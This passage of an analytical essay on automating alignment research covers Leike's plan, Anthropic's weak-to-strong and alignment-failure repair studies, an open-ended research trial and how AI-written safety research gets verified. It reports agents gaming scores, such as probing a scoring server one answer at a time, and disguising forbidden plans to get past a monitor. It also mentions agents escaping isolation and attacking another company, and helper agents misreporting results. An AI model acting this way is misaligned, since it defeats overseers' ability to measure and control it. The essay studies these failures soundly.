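AI systems do not have the same mix of skills as people, so the second premise is not true by definition, although it sounds that way. Leike told Filan that models are vastly better than people at some tasks and significantly worse at others. A model could therefore write experiments as well as any researcher but be poor at judging which ones are worth running.

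That weakness has been hard to fix. Leike's team spent much of 2025 on what he calls "hard fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. He reports little progress and does not know why. He says that automated alignment research is one of these tasks.

Leike offers several ways around the problem. Developers could write training examples of good research judgement, or they could let the AI try many things and repeat the experiments that produce interesting findings many times. Some areas of alignment research also have numerical measures of progress that agents can work to improve. Even if AI never acquires good judgement, Leike says, decisions that depend on it take very little of his team's time. That is a fair point, but the work left to people would still limit total output. If it is 5% of the present work, output can grow at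 most twentyfold, however many copies of the AI the company runs. That would be an enormous increase, but human researchers would still make all the most important decisions and would have to make them twenty times as often.

Matching one researcher is also different from matching a research community. A commenter on Leike's post argued that science corrects its errors because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. Copies of one model, or closely related models, will tend to make the same mistakes. Repeating an experiment many times, as Leike suggests, would expose a chance result but could easily miss an error of judgement that every copy shares. A company could reduce this problem by using models from different developers, though those models learn from much of the same data.

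### Whether people can align the researcher by reading its work

Leike has better evidence for the third premise. He says his team can read and understand what a human-level AI researcher does because alignment research is their own field. The improvement in audit scores during 2025 suggests that simple changes in training can correct bad behaviour that developers have found. Leike also said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research.

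People disputed this as soon as the 2022 essay appeared. In *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a discussion of it on the forum LessWrong, one participant offered a counting argument. Imagine every possible text of a certain length. Perhaps 2^200 of them would strike a human reviewer as promising alignment proposals, and only 2^100 of those would actually work. A text picked at random from the promising ones then works with a probability of

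2^100 ÷ 2^200 = 2^−100

which is practically zero. The numbers are invented, but the idea is that any search for proposals that look good will mostly find ones that only look good.

Another participant replied that the argument proves too much, because it applies equally to proposals by people and gives the same answer however skilled the reviewer is. That reply seems right, since neither a person nor a trained AI picks texts at random. But the argument does explain why the reviewer's approval is not enough. Something else has to make good proposals more likely, such as an experiment that would expose a bad one or a writer who is honestly trying to get it right. With an AI researcher, the writer's honesty is what is in doubt. Leike wrote in the discussion that people probably can't reliably tell good proposals from bad ones without help. He was more optimistic about people assisted by AI,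 which means that part of the checking also depends on AI.

Reading is also slow. Leike told Filan that once AI does the work of millions of researchers, nobody will be able to look at all of it. Developers can trust the AI researcher only as far as they can check it, but it is useful mainly because it produces far more than they could. Checking a random sample would help catch common faults but would do little against an agent that behaves badly only on rare, high-stakes occasions. Such an agent could do excellent research the rest of the time, so the quality of its work would not reveal its aims.

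### Whether the solution would arrive in time

*OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a 2023 commentary on the announcement, immediately objected that a human-level alignment researcher is also a human-level capabilities researcher, able to make AI more powerful. Leike had raised much the same worry in the interview with Filan and given two answers. He said that new models take months to train, and alignment researchers can use the existing one in the meantime. He also thought that if automation helps both fields equally, alignment gains more because it has fewer people.

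That second answer depends on how a company divides its AI researchers between alignment and capabilities. Suppose it employs 50 alignment researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers. If it adds 1,000 AI researchers to each group, the ratio of alignment to capabilities researchers improves from 1 to 20 to roughly 1 to 2. If it divides the AI researchers in the same proportions as its human staff, the ratio does not change. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* predicts that companies will keep the same proportions, because they already assign most of their staff to capabilities and will face the same competitive pressure later. Leike does not claim that there will be enough time. In 2026 he wrote that AI had begun to automate AI research, and that people "might not have much time" to work out how to align superintelligence.

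### Who aligns the researcher?

The plan can seem to postpone the problem, because someone has to align the AI before it can solve alignment. In 2023, Filan told Leike that a good alignment researcher has to be clever, creative, able to plan and very good at thinking about how AI goes wrong, and that this combination is worrying in a system nobody has aligned yet. He asked what problems would be left for the AI to solve if people managed to align it.

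Leike first questioned whether the AI researcher needs all those qualities. The AI could do small, well-defined tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, and developers could combine many such tasks into a larger project. No single task would require a long-term goal. Filan objected that deciding what to do next requires an idea of the whole project, and that such decisions are a large part of alignment research. Leike agreed but said developers could describe the wider goals in the instructions. In training, people would reward the AI for suggestions that look good now, so it would not learn by pursuing an outcome years away. He said this might make the AI less capable, but it would only have to be useful to its developers, not compete with other products.

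This makes the AI less likely to acquire long-term aims of its own, but the reviewer's errors become a problem again, because the AI would learn to make suggestions that people approve of. In the three years since, AI companies have also trained agents to work towards a result for long stretches. The agents at OpenAI that attacked Hugging Face were trained this way, and had very little in common with a model that suggests one experiment at a time.

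His other answer was that aligning a superintelligence poses problems that aligning a human-level researcher does not. People could still follow the reasoning of a researcher that works roughly as they do, and it would need to behave well only in a narrow range of research tasks. A superintelligence would work much faster, on a much larger scale and in every field, and people would need far more confidence in it. This is a good reply to the charge that nothing is left to solve, because someone who can supervise a competent colleague may still not know how to supervise a system that no one understands.

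The proposal does not explain how developers would know that they had succeeded in aligning the first AI researcher. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic treats automating alignment research as an especially important use of AI, but he also sees a chicken-and-egg problem. He thinks an AI capable and powerful enough to help substantially would also be in a position to disempower humanity, so developers would need a substantial degree of alignment before they could use it safely. Alignment researchers asked by the publication Transformer knew of no public benchmark for telling whether a model was ready and no agreement on what would be good enough.

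Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares take the case against Leike's plan further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a human-level AI could not solve alignment any more than people can. "You'd need an AI smart enough to exceed humanity's geniuses", they write, and they argue that such an AI would be too dangerous to build or trust before alignment was solved.

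Joshua Clymer, a researcher at Redwood Research who posts as joshc, replied in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) that he does not think the work requires a genius. In his view, developers need agents they can trust with machine learning projects that take about a year, and thousands of these agents could work together. Each generation would then align a slightly more capable one, so no AI would have to align something vastly smarter than itself. Clymer thinks the first of these agents might scheme or might simply follow instructions, and that nobody has grounds to be confident either way.

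One commenter on his post objected that an agent people could trust with a year of research would already be close to a solution to alignment, and that models at the time still cheated on programming tasks that take an hour. The commenter also doubted that alignment is a single property that one generation of models can pass to the next, since it may consist of thousands of separate lessons. A method that stops a model from making up facts, for example, does little to stop it from flattering its users. If so, overseers would keep facing problems unlike the ones they had already solved as systems became more capable, even if each increase in capability was small.

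Experience so far does not settle the dispute. Models have helped alignment researchers a great deal without trying to disempower anyone, which counts against the stronger view that any AI able to help is already a mortal danger. But Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about an AI able to *solve* the problem, which nobody has built. In 2023 Leike proposed measuring whether useful research skills arrive before dangerous ones, such as lying convincingly or breaking through security to copy itself. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents could escape from isolation and break into another company. That is far short of taking over the world, but it suggests that dangerous skills may be arriving first, because Leike had reported six months earlier that his team still could not reliably train AI on the hardest parts of research.

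The first AI researcher is probably easier to align than a superintelligence. People can read its work, test it, compare it with their own, and often correct it if it falls short. They would lose much of that advantage as soon as its successors passed human level. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Leike and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger both say the hardest problem is overseeing systems smarter than people, and Hubinger says that nobody has yet seen how current methods will cope with it.

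## What AI systems have achieved as alignment researchers

In 2026, researchers began to measure how much alignment research AI systems can do by themselves. In two studies at Anthropic, Claude agents got better results than human researchers on problems where a computer could score every attempt. A team based mainly at Princeton University gave similar agents two research questions whose answers a computer could not score, and expert graders rejected the results for both.

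### Weak-to-strong supervision

Anthropic's first study, from April, took up the problem that Burns and colleagues had studied at OpenAI in 2023, when they trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model. Researchers call this weak-to-strong supervision. Burns and colleagues named their measure, the share of the gap that the student closes, "performance gap recovered". Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of answers right. The strong model gets 80% after training on correct labels, which is its ceiling, but 75% after training on the teacher's. The performance gap recovered is

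(75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.75

so the student has made up three quarters of the difference. A value of 1 would mean that it reached 80%, not that it got everything right. The measure also magnifies small changes when the gap is narrow. In this example each percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.05, but with a ceiling of 65% it would be worth 0.2.

A student can beat its teacher because it doesn't have to learn the whole task from the teacher's labels. A model that can write complicated code has probably already learned something about whether code does what a user wanted, and the labels only have to bring that knowledge out. But Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments may make this look easier than it will be. Future models will know human behaviour very well, so they may copy their supervisors' errors more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. GPT-4 had also read many examples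 of people doing tasks like those in the experiments well, but nobody has written examples of superhuman work for future models to learn from.

Later results were less encouraging than the original ones. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried several methods for improving on plain training with weak labels. Only the method that favours confident predictions showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

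### Nine agents and a scoring server

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a small open model with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the student had four billion. The student had to learn which of two chatbot answers people prefer. OpenAI's methods had done particularly badly on this kind of task.

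Each agent had an isolated workspace where it could write code and train models. The agents shared findings on a forum and passed code to one another. A remote server scored their predictions against correct answers that the agents could not see, and returned the score. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each training example gets, and left everything else to the agents.

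Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier studies, and their best result was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent per hour.

The comparison is less lopsided than it looks, because the two researchers would have put in about 110 hours if they worked eight hours a day for seven days, and they were tuning existing methods rather than searching for new ones. The experiment shows that a company can cheaply buy hundreds of hours of useful experimentation and have the results within a week, but not that an agent accomplishes more per hour than a researcher.

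The agents' methods were mostly clever ways of dealing with bad labels. One, which scored 0.75, compares the strong model's internal representations of the training examples. If an example has a different label from others that the model represents similarly, that label is probably a mistake. The method combines this with a few related checks and trains only on the better half of the examples. Another, which scored 0.78, estimates how likely each label is to be right by combining the teacher's confidence with the strong model's own prediction. It corrects the labels, trains the student on them, and repeats the process with the improved student's predictions. Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' ideas, and checking them took far less time than coming up with them would have.

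Without the vague starting points, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and achieved almost three times the human score, instead of more than four times. Giving them a fixed workflow also made them worse, because they could no longer test a hunch with a small experiment before committing to full training. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Leike's team had failed to train that judgement into its models the year before. Volume can replace it only where testing an idea takes few resources and the test is reliable.

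### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

Wen and colleagues next applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, where the student had to judge whether an answer or a program was correct. They adjusted the settings but not the methods. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, still about twice the human result. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. It relied heavily on what the strong model would have guessed without training, and those guesses were much poorer for code.

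According to the full report, the researchers also tried the label-correcting method, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary describes this method as the agents' most effective, but another had scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues do not report a production test of that one.

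The method failed its only test on a commercial model, but they suspect that they used it badly. It needs the strong model to have a clear opinion about which of two answers is better, and they had the model reply with a single letter, without reasoning first. That may well explain the failure, and they tried only one idea.

### How the agents gamed the score

Some of the agents found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In math, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. In coding, an agent ran the programs to see which ones worked.

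In another trick, agents extracted hidden answers from the scoring server. An agent submitted its predictions, changed a single one and submitted them again. If the score went up, the new answer was right, and if it went down, the old one was. The agents used this on the five test questions they were least sure about. They also trained the same model repeatedly from different random starting points, kept the version that happened to score best and used it to train the next.

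Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. But none of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they closed one loophole the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Three months later, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also trying to trick a scorer.

If an agent can score its work without limit, tries enough variations and keeps the best one, some of its improvement will come from quirks of those test questions, even if the agent is honest. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become part of the agents' development process. The 0.97 result is therefore probably too high, and the results in mathematics and coding are better evidence of what the agents discovered.

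### Repairing ten alignment failures

Weak-to-strong supervision is a stand-in for a future problem, but Anthropic's second study was about faults that models have now. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covered ten of these faults, all with existing tests.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user |
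| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
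| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to repair small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Other agents first surveyed the published research. Each of the five then proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it could not invent a justification afterwards. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used the tests' own data or copied answers from a more capable model. Each approved method was used to train a model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the trained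 model and posted the result on a leaderboard.

The agents knew which benchmarks counted towards their score but never saw the test questions. They also submitted trained models rather than predictions, so they couldn't game the score by changing one answer at a time.

### A score that punishes neglect

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had closed:

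(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that improves from 40% to 70% has closed half the distance to a perfect score. This is a harder standard than performance gap recovered, whose ceiling is the best the model could do with good labels.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the results. To calculate it for three benchmarks, multiply the three shares together and take the cube root. Suppose a method closes 90% of the distance on two benchmarks and makes no progress on the third. The ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is

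∛(0.9 × 0.9 × 0) = 0

because multiplying by zero gives zero. If the method closed 10% on the third benchmark, the geometric mean would be about 43%. A benchmark on which the model got worse also sends the whole score to zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by mastering two tests and ignoring another. When Chen and colleagues let agents work on a single benchmark instead, the improvement did not carry over to new tests.

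The agents made progress on all ten failures. According to Anthropic, the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the distance to a perfect score, depending on the failure. Chen and colleagues then ran three checks. They used a benchmark that the agents did not know about, and the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. They applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. They also used a tool called Petri to run automated audits, like the ones that Leike relies on, and the trained models did better than the originals in nearly every audit. The audits are probably the best of the three checks, because nobody had used their results to choose the methods. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and judged them.

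These checks are much stronger than those in the April experiment, but they are still narrow, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose unseen benchmarks that test the same cause of each failure. For example, they tested the repair for deception in new situations that give a model a reason to lie. A model can also lie because someone instructs it to, which they regard as a separate problem that the same repair might not solve.

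### What the repairs cost

Safety training can make a model worse at other tasks. Chen and colleagues checked for this by testing general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, and rejected any method that caused a statistically clear decline. According to Anthropic's summary, the successful methods improved the target benchmarks "without degrading capabilities".

The detailed results do not support such a strong claim. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten of the winning methods, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. These methods passed because the test was too small to establish a decline of less than roughly 11 to 13 points. But if the training had no effect, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and all ten would fall about once in a thousand times. The real odds are less extreme because some of the failures share a base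 model. Chen and colleagues say only that the methods "largely" preserve capability, and that their check can rule out a collapse but not a smaller loss.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of trying.

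The paper says this is not a direct comparison. The agents could see how a method had scored and then improve it, but the human researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them. This was a severe handicap because the score is a geometric mean, so an idea that works on two benchmarks but slightly worsens a third scores zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check.

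The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it is. Suppose all 150 methods would really close 50% of the distance, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest measurement would typically be about 63%, although no method is better than any other. Picking the best of a handful of human ideas inflates the result much less.

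Anthropic's summary reports an even larger gap for deception. The agents closed 85% of the distance on average across several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20%. But this compares the best results of long searches with typical untested proposals. Anthropic also says that the best AI method did 20% better than the best human one, which puts the best human method at around 60% to 70%. The best AI and human methods were both based on training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure.

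A competent researcher with a good idea therefore achieved most of the gain on the first attempt, and the agents improved on that by testing repeatedly. The agents were also much cheaper, at about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training itself, compared with $150 an hour in pay for a human researcher. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

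They also found that agents starting from a human idea did no better than agents choosing their own direction, and concluded that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. This is true only in a limited sense, because every agent could read published research, which already gave them plenty of human ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published technique.

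Chen and colleagues published the study on Anthropic's blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The preprint's title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures. The blog post also describes the benchmarks as objective, while the preprint says only that people specified them in advance. The preprint's wording is more accurate, since people had to identify each failure and find good tests for it before the agents could start.

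### Cheating in the August study

The safeguards against cheating worked better than in April. The researchers' monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Some agents designed training data to imitate a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the monitor would approve it. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among the methods the researchers reported.

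The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning. Chen and colleagues point out that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

### One Claude model trains another

One part of the August study resembles the plan in which each AI agent helps to align its successor. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had been through only the first part of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. Over about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets, and the best closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score on audits covering all ten failures. The version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after full alignment training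 closed 72%. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic says is about 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure.

This is a much better result on a commercial model than the April method achieved with Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 5 had to improve ten scores, while Anthropic's normal training also has to prepare a model for situations those scores don't cover. Chen and colleagues say that the finding does not apply to alignment as a whole. The experiment also involved models of similar ability. Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158 on an index that combines many capability tests.

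It is also unclear whether such repairs last. Companies train models extensively with reinforcement learning on coding and other long tasks, and the researchers did not test whether their improvements would survive this training. The omission matters because the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had learned some of its cheating during such training.

### Two questions without a score

Much research has no score to optimize, so someone has to decide which hypotheses to test, what evidence would settle them and when to give up on an approach. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can make these decisions. The study gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents could not look up the findings, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the agents' work.

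One question, which researchers at AISI had worked on, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. This is close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with $3,000 to spend on Claude, plus credit for running experiments.

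Reviewers gave the personas paper a 2 and the other paper a 1, on a scale from 1 (strong rejection) to 6 (strong acceptance). They thought the agents had chosen their data and experiments poorly and drawn conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in their computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments. People helped only with practical matters, such as fixing one software bug, extending the deadline and asking for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. The agents also started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the ones the original authors first considered.

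The agents went wrong when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests with artificial data, and spent the remaining 110 hours or so arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy", because a few failed attempts do not show that every attempt would fail.

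Each agent could send its drafts to an AI reviewer, which never accepted one in about fifteen rounds of revision. The reviewer raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and neither started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half their Claude budget unspent. They also forgot instructions as the project went on, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

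Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Helper agents misreported results five times, and each time the agent in charge noticed and corrected the mistake. These agents seem to have failed through poor judgement rather than dishonesty.

### How far to trust the negative result

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. They had also answered the same questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the study's design and interpretation. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing.

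None of this seems likely to have caused good papers to be rejected. The reviewers mainly criticized the choice of data and the reasoning. More time or money would not obviously have improved either, and the agents had plenty of both left. To check whether the result depended on one model or its software, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found a more realistic dataset but made most of the same mistakes. It also spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days, so it had almost nothing left to test its final idea properly.

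The finding may soon be out of date. Opus 4.8 did noticeably worse without extended reasoning in the trial runs, so better models may well improve on its results. The team plans to repeat the experiment on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. It could not use Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research.

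### What the agents gain from a score

Chen's agents and Kirgis's agents ran on the same model, so the model alone cannot explain why one group succeeded and the other failed. Chen's agents had a leaderboard that quickly showed whether an idea had worked and how much room for improvement remained. Kirgis's agents had to decide whether an experiment had failed because the idea was bad or because the experiment was badly designed. They tended to conclude that the idea was bad, even when the experiment was too small to support any conclusion.

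But the studies differ in other ways too. Chen's agents competed with untested ideas that people had developed in a day, whereas Kirgis's agents had to meet the standard of a top conference on questions that had taken experts months. A fairer test would give agents a problem that has a score but hide the score from them. For example, they could work on weak-to-strong supervision without the scoring server, and decide for themselves when to stop and which method to recommend. Researchers could then compare the recommended method with the one that scored best, which would measure the agents' judgement on a problem where people still know the answer.

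Agents working toward a score can also learn to ignore whatever it does not measure directly. In *Athanor* (October 2026), four agents working without human help trained a raw model until it performed as well as the version its developer had released. This was an impressive project, though it was capability work rather than alignment research. The agents mostly combined known methods, and all settled on the same public data within an hour. They were good at noticing when that data was in the wrong format or too difficult, but rarely checked whether its answers were correct.

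In both Anthropic studies, people made scoring possible by choosing the problem, finding or building the tests, and closing loopholes as the agents discovered them. For the August study, they read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for every benchmark they considered. The agents automated the search for methods, which took up much of the researchers' time. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is now designing good evaluations. That seems right for problems like theirs, but it leaves out failures that are too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test. Other failures might appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each attempted repair slow to check.

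Anthropic hopes that weak-to-strong supervision can eventually extend automation to research whose results can't be scored. If agents found a method that worked in every field, developers could use it to train the agents to judge vaguer things, such as whether a research project is worth starting. So far, the best method has worked almost as well on mathematics as on chat, and about half as well on coding. A different method had no clear effect in production. Judging research probably differs more from rating chatbot answers than coding does. Without reliable correct answers, developers also couldn't work out the strong model's ceiling, so they would have no direct way to tell whether the method had worked.

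## Whether people can check the research

Bowkis and colleagues argue in a May 2026 paper that an AI doing alignment research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AI is honestly trying to help. They set aside deliberate sabotage and worry that mistakes nobody notices could end up in the overall safety assessment.

### Crisp tasks and hard-to-check tasks

A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, so experts can verify the result and will agree about it. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but many are still easy to judge. For example, people can recognize a bus in a photograph even though nobody can say exactly what makes the photograph show one. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those whose results people systematically misjudge. Leike calls these hard fuzzy tasks, and Bowkis and colleagues call them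 "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A simpler name is hard-to-check tasks.

People who work on capabilities can usually train a model, run a benchmark and see whether the score went up. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model would do something harmful in real use, but they can't safely test this by giving it the chance. They instead study stand-ins, such as questions that tempt the model to lie, weaker models that they have trained to misbehave, or signals inside the network, and then judge what the results imply about the model's behavior in real use. If Agent 4 tells the truth in 1,000 test conversations, researchers can count them unambiguously, but they have to use judgment to decide whether it would also tell the truth after a month of running a company's research servers.

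Scientists have often been bad at such judgements. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the luminiferous aether, although they had little evidence for it. They abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physicists could correct their mistake because they could run experiments that exposed it. In alignment, people may discover that a safety assessment was too optimistic only by deploying a misaligned system. Charlie Griffin calls tasks with this problem "unsafe to verify" in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for AISI's alignment team.

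The contrast with physics is slightly overstated. OpenAI and Anthropic learned things from the incidents of July 2026 that their tests had missed, and the damage was limited. Developers can keep learning this way as long as a misbehaving model cannot do anything irreversible. But they may not know when that stops being true, and from then on they need to get the judgement right the first time.

### Mistakes in a single study

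An AI system that learns a hard-to-check task from people's ratings will pick up the flaws in those ratings. Training also changes which mistakes remain. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in a batch of papers, reviewers catch 80, and training on their verdicts then removes 90% of the errors they can catch and none of the others. The agent now makes 28 errors, and reviewers still miss 20 of them. Its work is much better, but the share of errors that get past review has risen from 20% to 71%. A reviewer who used to find 80 mistakes and now finds eight could easily conclude that hardly any are left.

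These numbers are invented, and real training could be worse, because it may reward new mistakes that look convincing. Human researchers write for reviewers too, but Bowkis and colleagues think training optimises an AI's work for approval much more heavily.

AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model taking the test can see the name. This is trivial to fix once noticed, but a reviewer may not think to look for it. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so they could identify an AI-written test as a test from details that no reviewer would check.

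There is little evidence of this problem yet. The experts who rejected the two papers by Kirgis's agents mostly complained about badly chosen data and conclusions that did not follow, which are mistakes that human researchers commonly make. But the experts could only report the errors they recognised.

The amount of research makes checking harder, because reviewers with many AI-written papers to read will read quickly and miss more. Once agents also invent the measures of progress, a flaw in one measure would affect every study that relies on it.

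Eventually, some arguments may be too hard for any person to follow. A proposal for aligning a superintelligence could depend on concepts that people don't have, or on rules of thumb that an AI learned from patterns across vast amounts of data. This is less of a concern with the first, roughly human-level AI researchers than with their successors.

Bowkis and colleagues posted a summary of their paper on LessWrong, where one commenter who works on verifying physical AI systems thought the hard part was smaller than the paper suggests. Engineers in that field list the situations that matter, record which ones their tests have covered, and keep searching for situations they missed. This lets them measure part of what would otherwise be a vague overall judgement. The commenter conceded that this would not show whether a test is relevant to alignment, and that the hardest cases are systems that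 behave differently because someone is measuring them. Models that can recognise tests already pose this problem.

### Mistakes in combining studies

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound. Suppose a company has ten studies of Agent 4. Each has a 0.9 probability of a favourable result if Agent 4 is safe, and a 0.3 probability if it is not. Before seeing any results, the company considers Agent 4 equally likely to be safe or unsafe. All ten results are favourable.

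If the studies are independent, each result multiplies the odds that Agent 4 is safe by 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3. Ten of them give odds of

3^10 = 59,049 to 1

so the risk is about 1 in 59,000.

Now suppose that all ten studies depend on the same assumption, and that there is a 10% chance the assumption is false. If it is, each study comes out favourable with a probability of 0.9 whether or not Agent 4 is safe. The probability of getting ten favourable results from an unsafe agent is then

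0.9 × 0.3^10 + 0.1 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.035

For a safe agent it is still 0.9^10, or about 0.35. So the odds that Agent 4 is safe are only about 10 to 1, which leaves about a 1 in 11 chance that it is unsafe.

Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the assumption is false, so more studies of the same kind barely reduce it. Three favourable studies would bring the risk down to about 12% and ten would bring it to 9%, where it would stay even after a thousand. A single extra study that does not depend on the assumption would reduce it much further, to about 3%. If the company could check the assumption itself and reduce the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the risk would fall to about 1%.

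The assumption could be a theory about how AI systems work. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on the persona selection model, a recent attempt to explain why AI assistants might behave like humans. Studies can also share a flawed method, reviewers with the same blind spots, or authors that are copies of one model. Human research has some of these problems too, though its authors are not copies of one another.

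Some of the connections are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same technique. But the number of pairs to check grows quickly, from 45 for ten papers to 499,500 for 1,000. A group of papers can also depend on one another even when no two of them do. And the connections can change suddenly. If Agent 4 learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had ruled this out would fail at the same time.

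A company could simplify the connections by asking an agent to pick out the few studies that matter most, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice. Engineers who write safety cases sometimes use Bayesian belief networks to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, which should help with the dependencies that somebody has noticed.

The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if the safeguards always fail together. Dung and Mai also compare seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively conclude that many of the techniques share weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical and does not measure how often the techniques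 would fail together. They recommend that researchers often favour a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others over a more reliable one that fails when the others do. The example of the ten studies supports this advice, because the one study with a different basis was worth more than hundreds of similar ones.

Another commenter on LessWrong compared the problem to the financial crisis of 2008. Banks had priced bundles of loans with a formula that used correlations from a period when house prices had only risen. Each calculation was reasonable by the standards of the time, but the total position was disastrous once prices fell. The commenter doubted that better ways of combining the evidence would have helped, since nobody involved had reason to question the assumptions behind it.

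### Would people simply trust AI research less?

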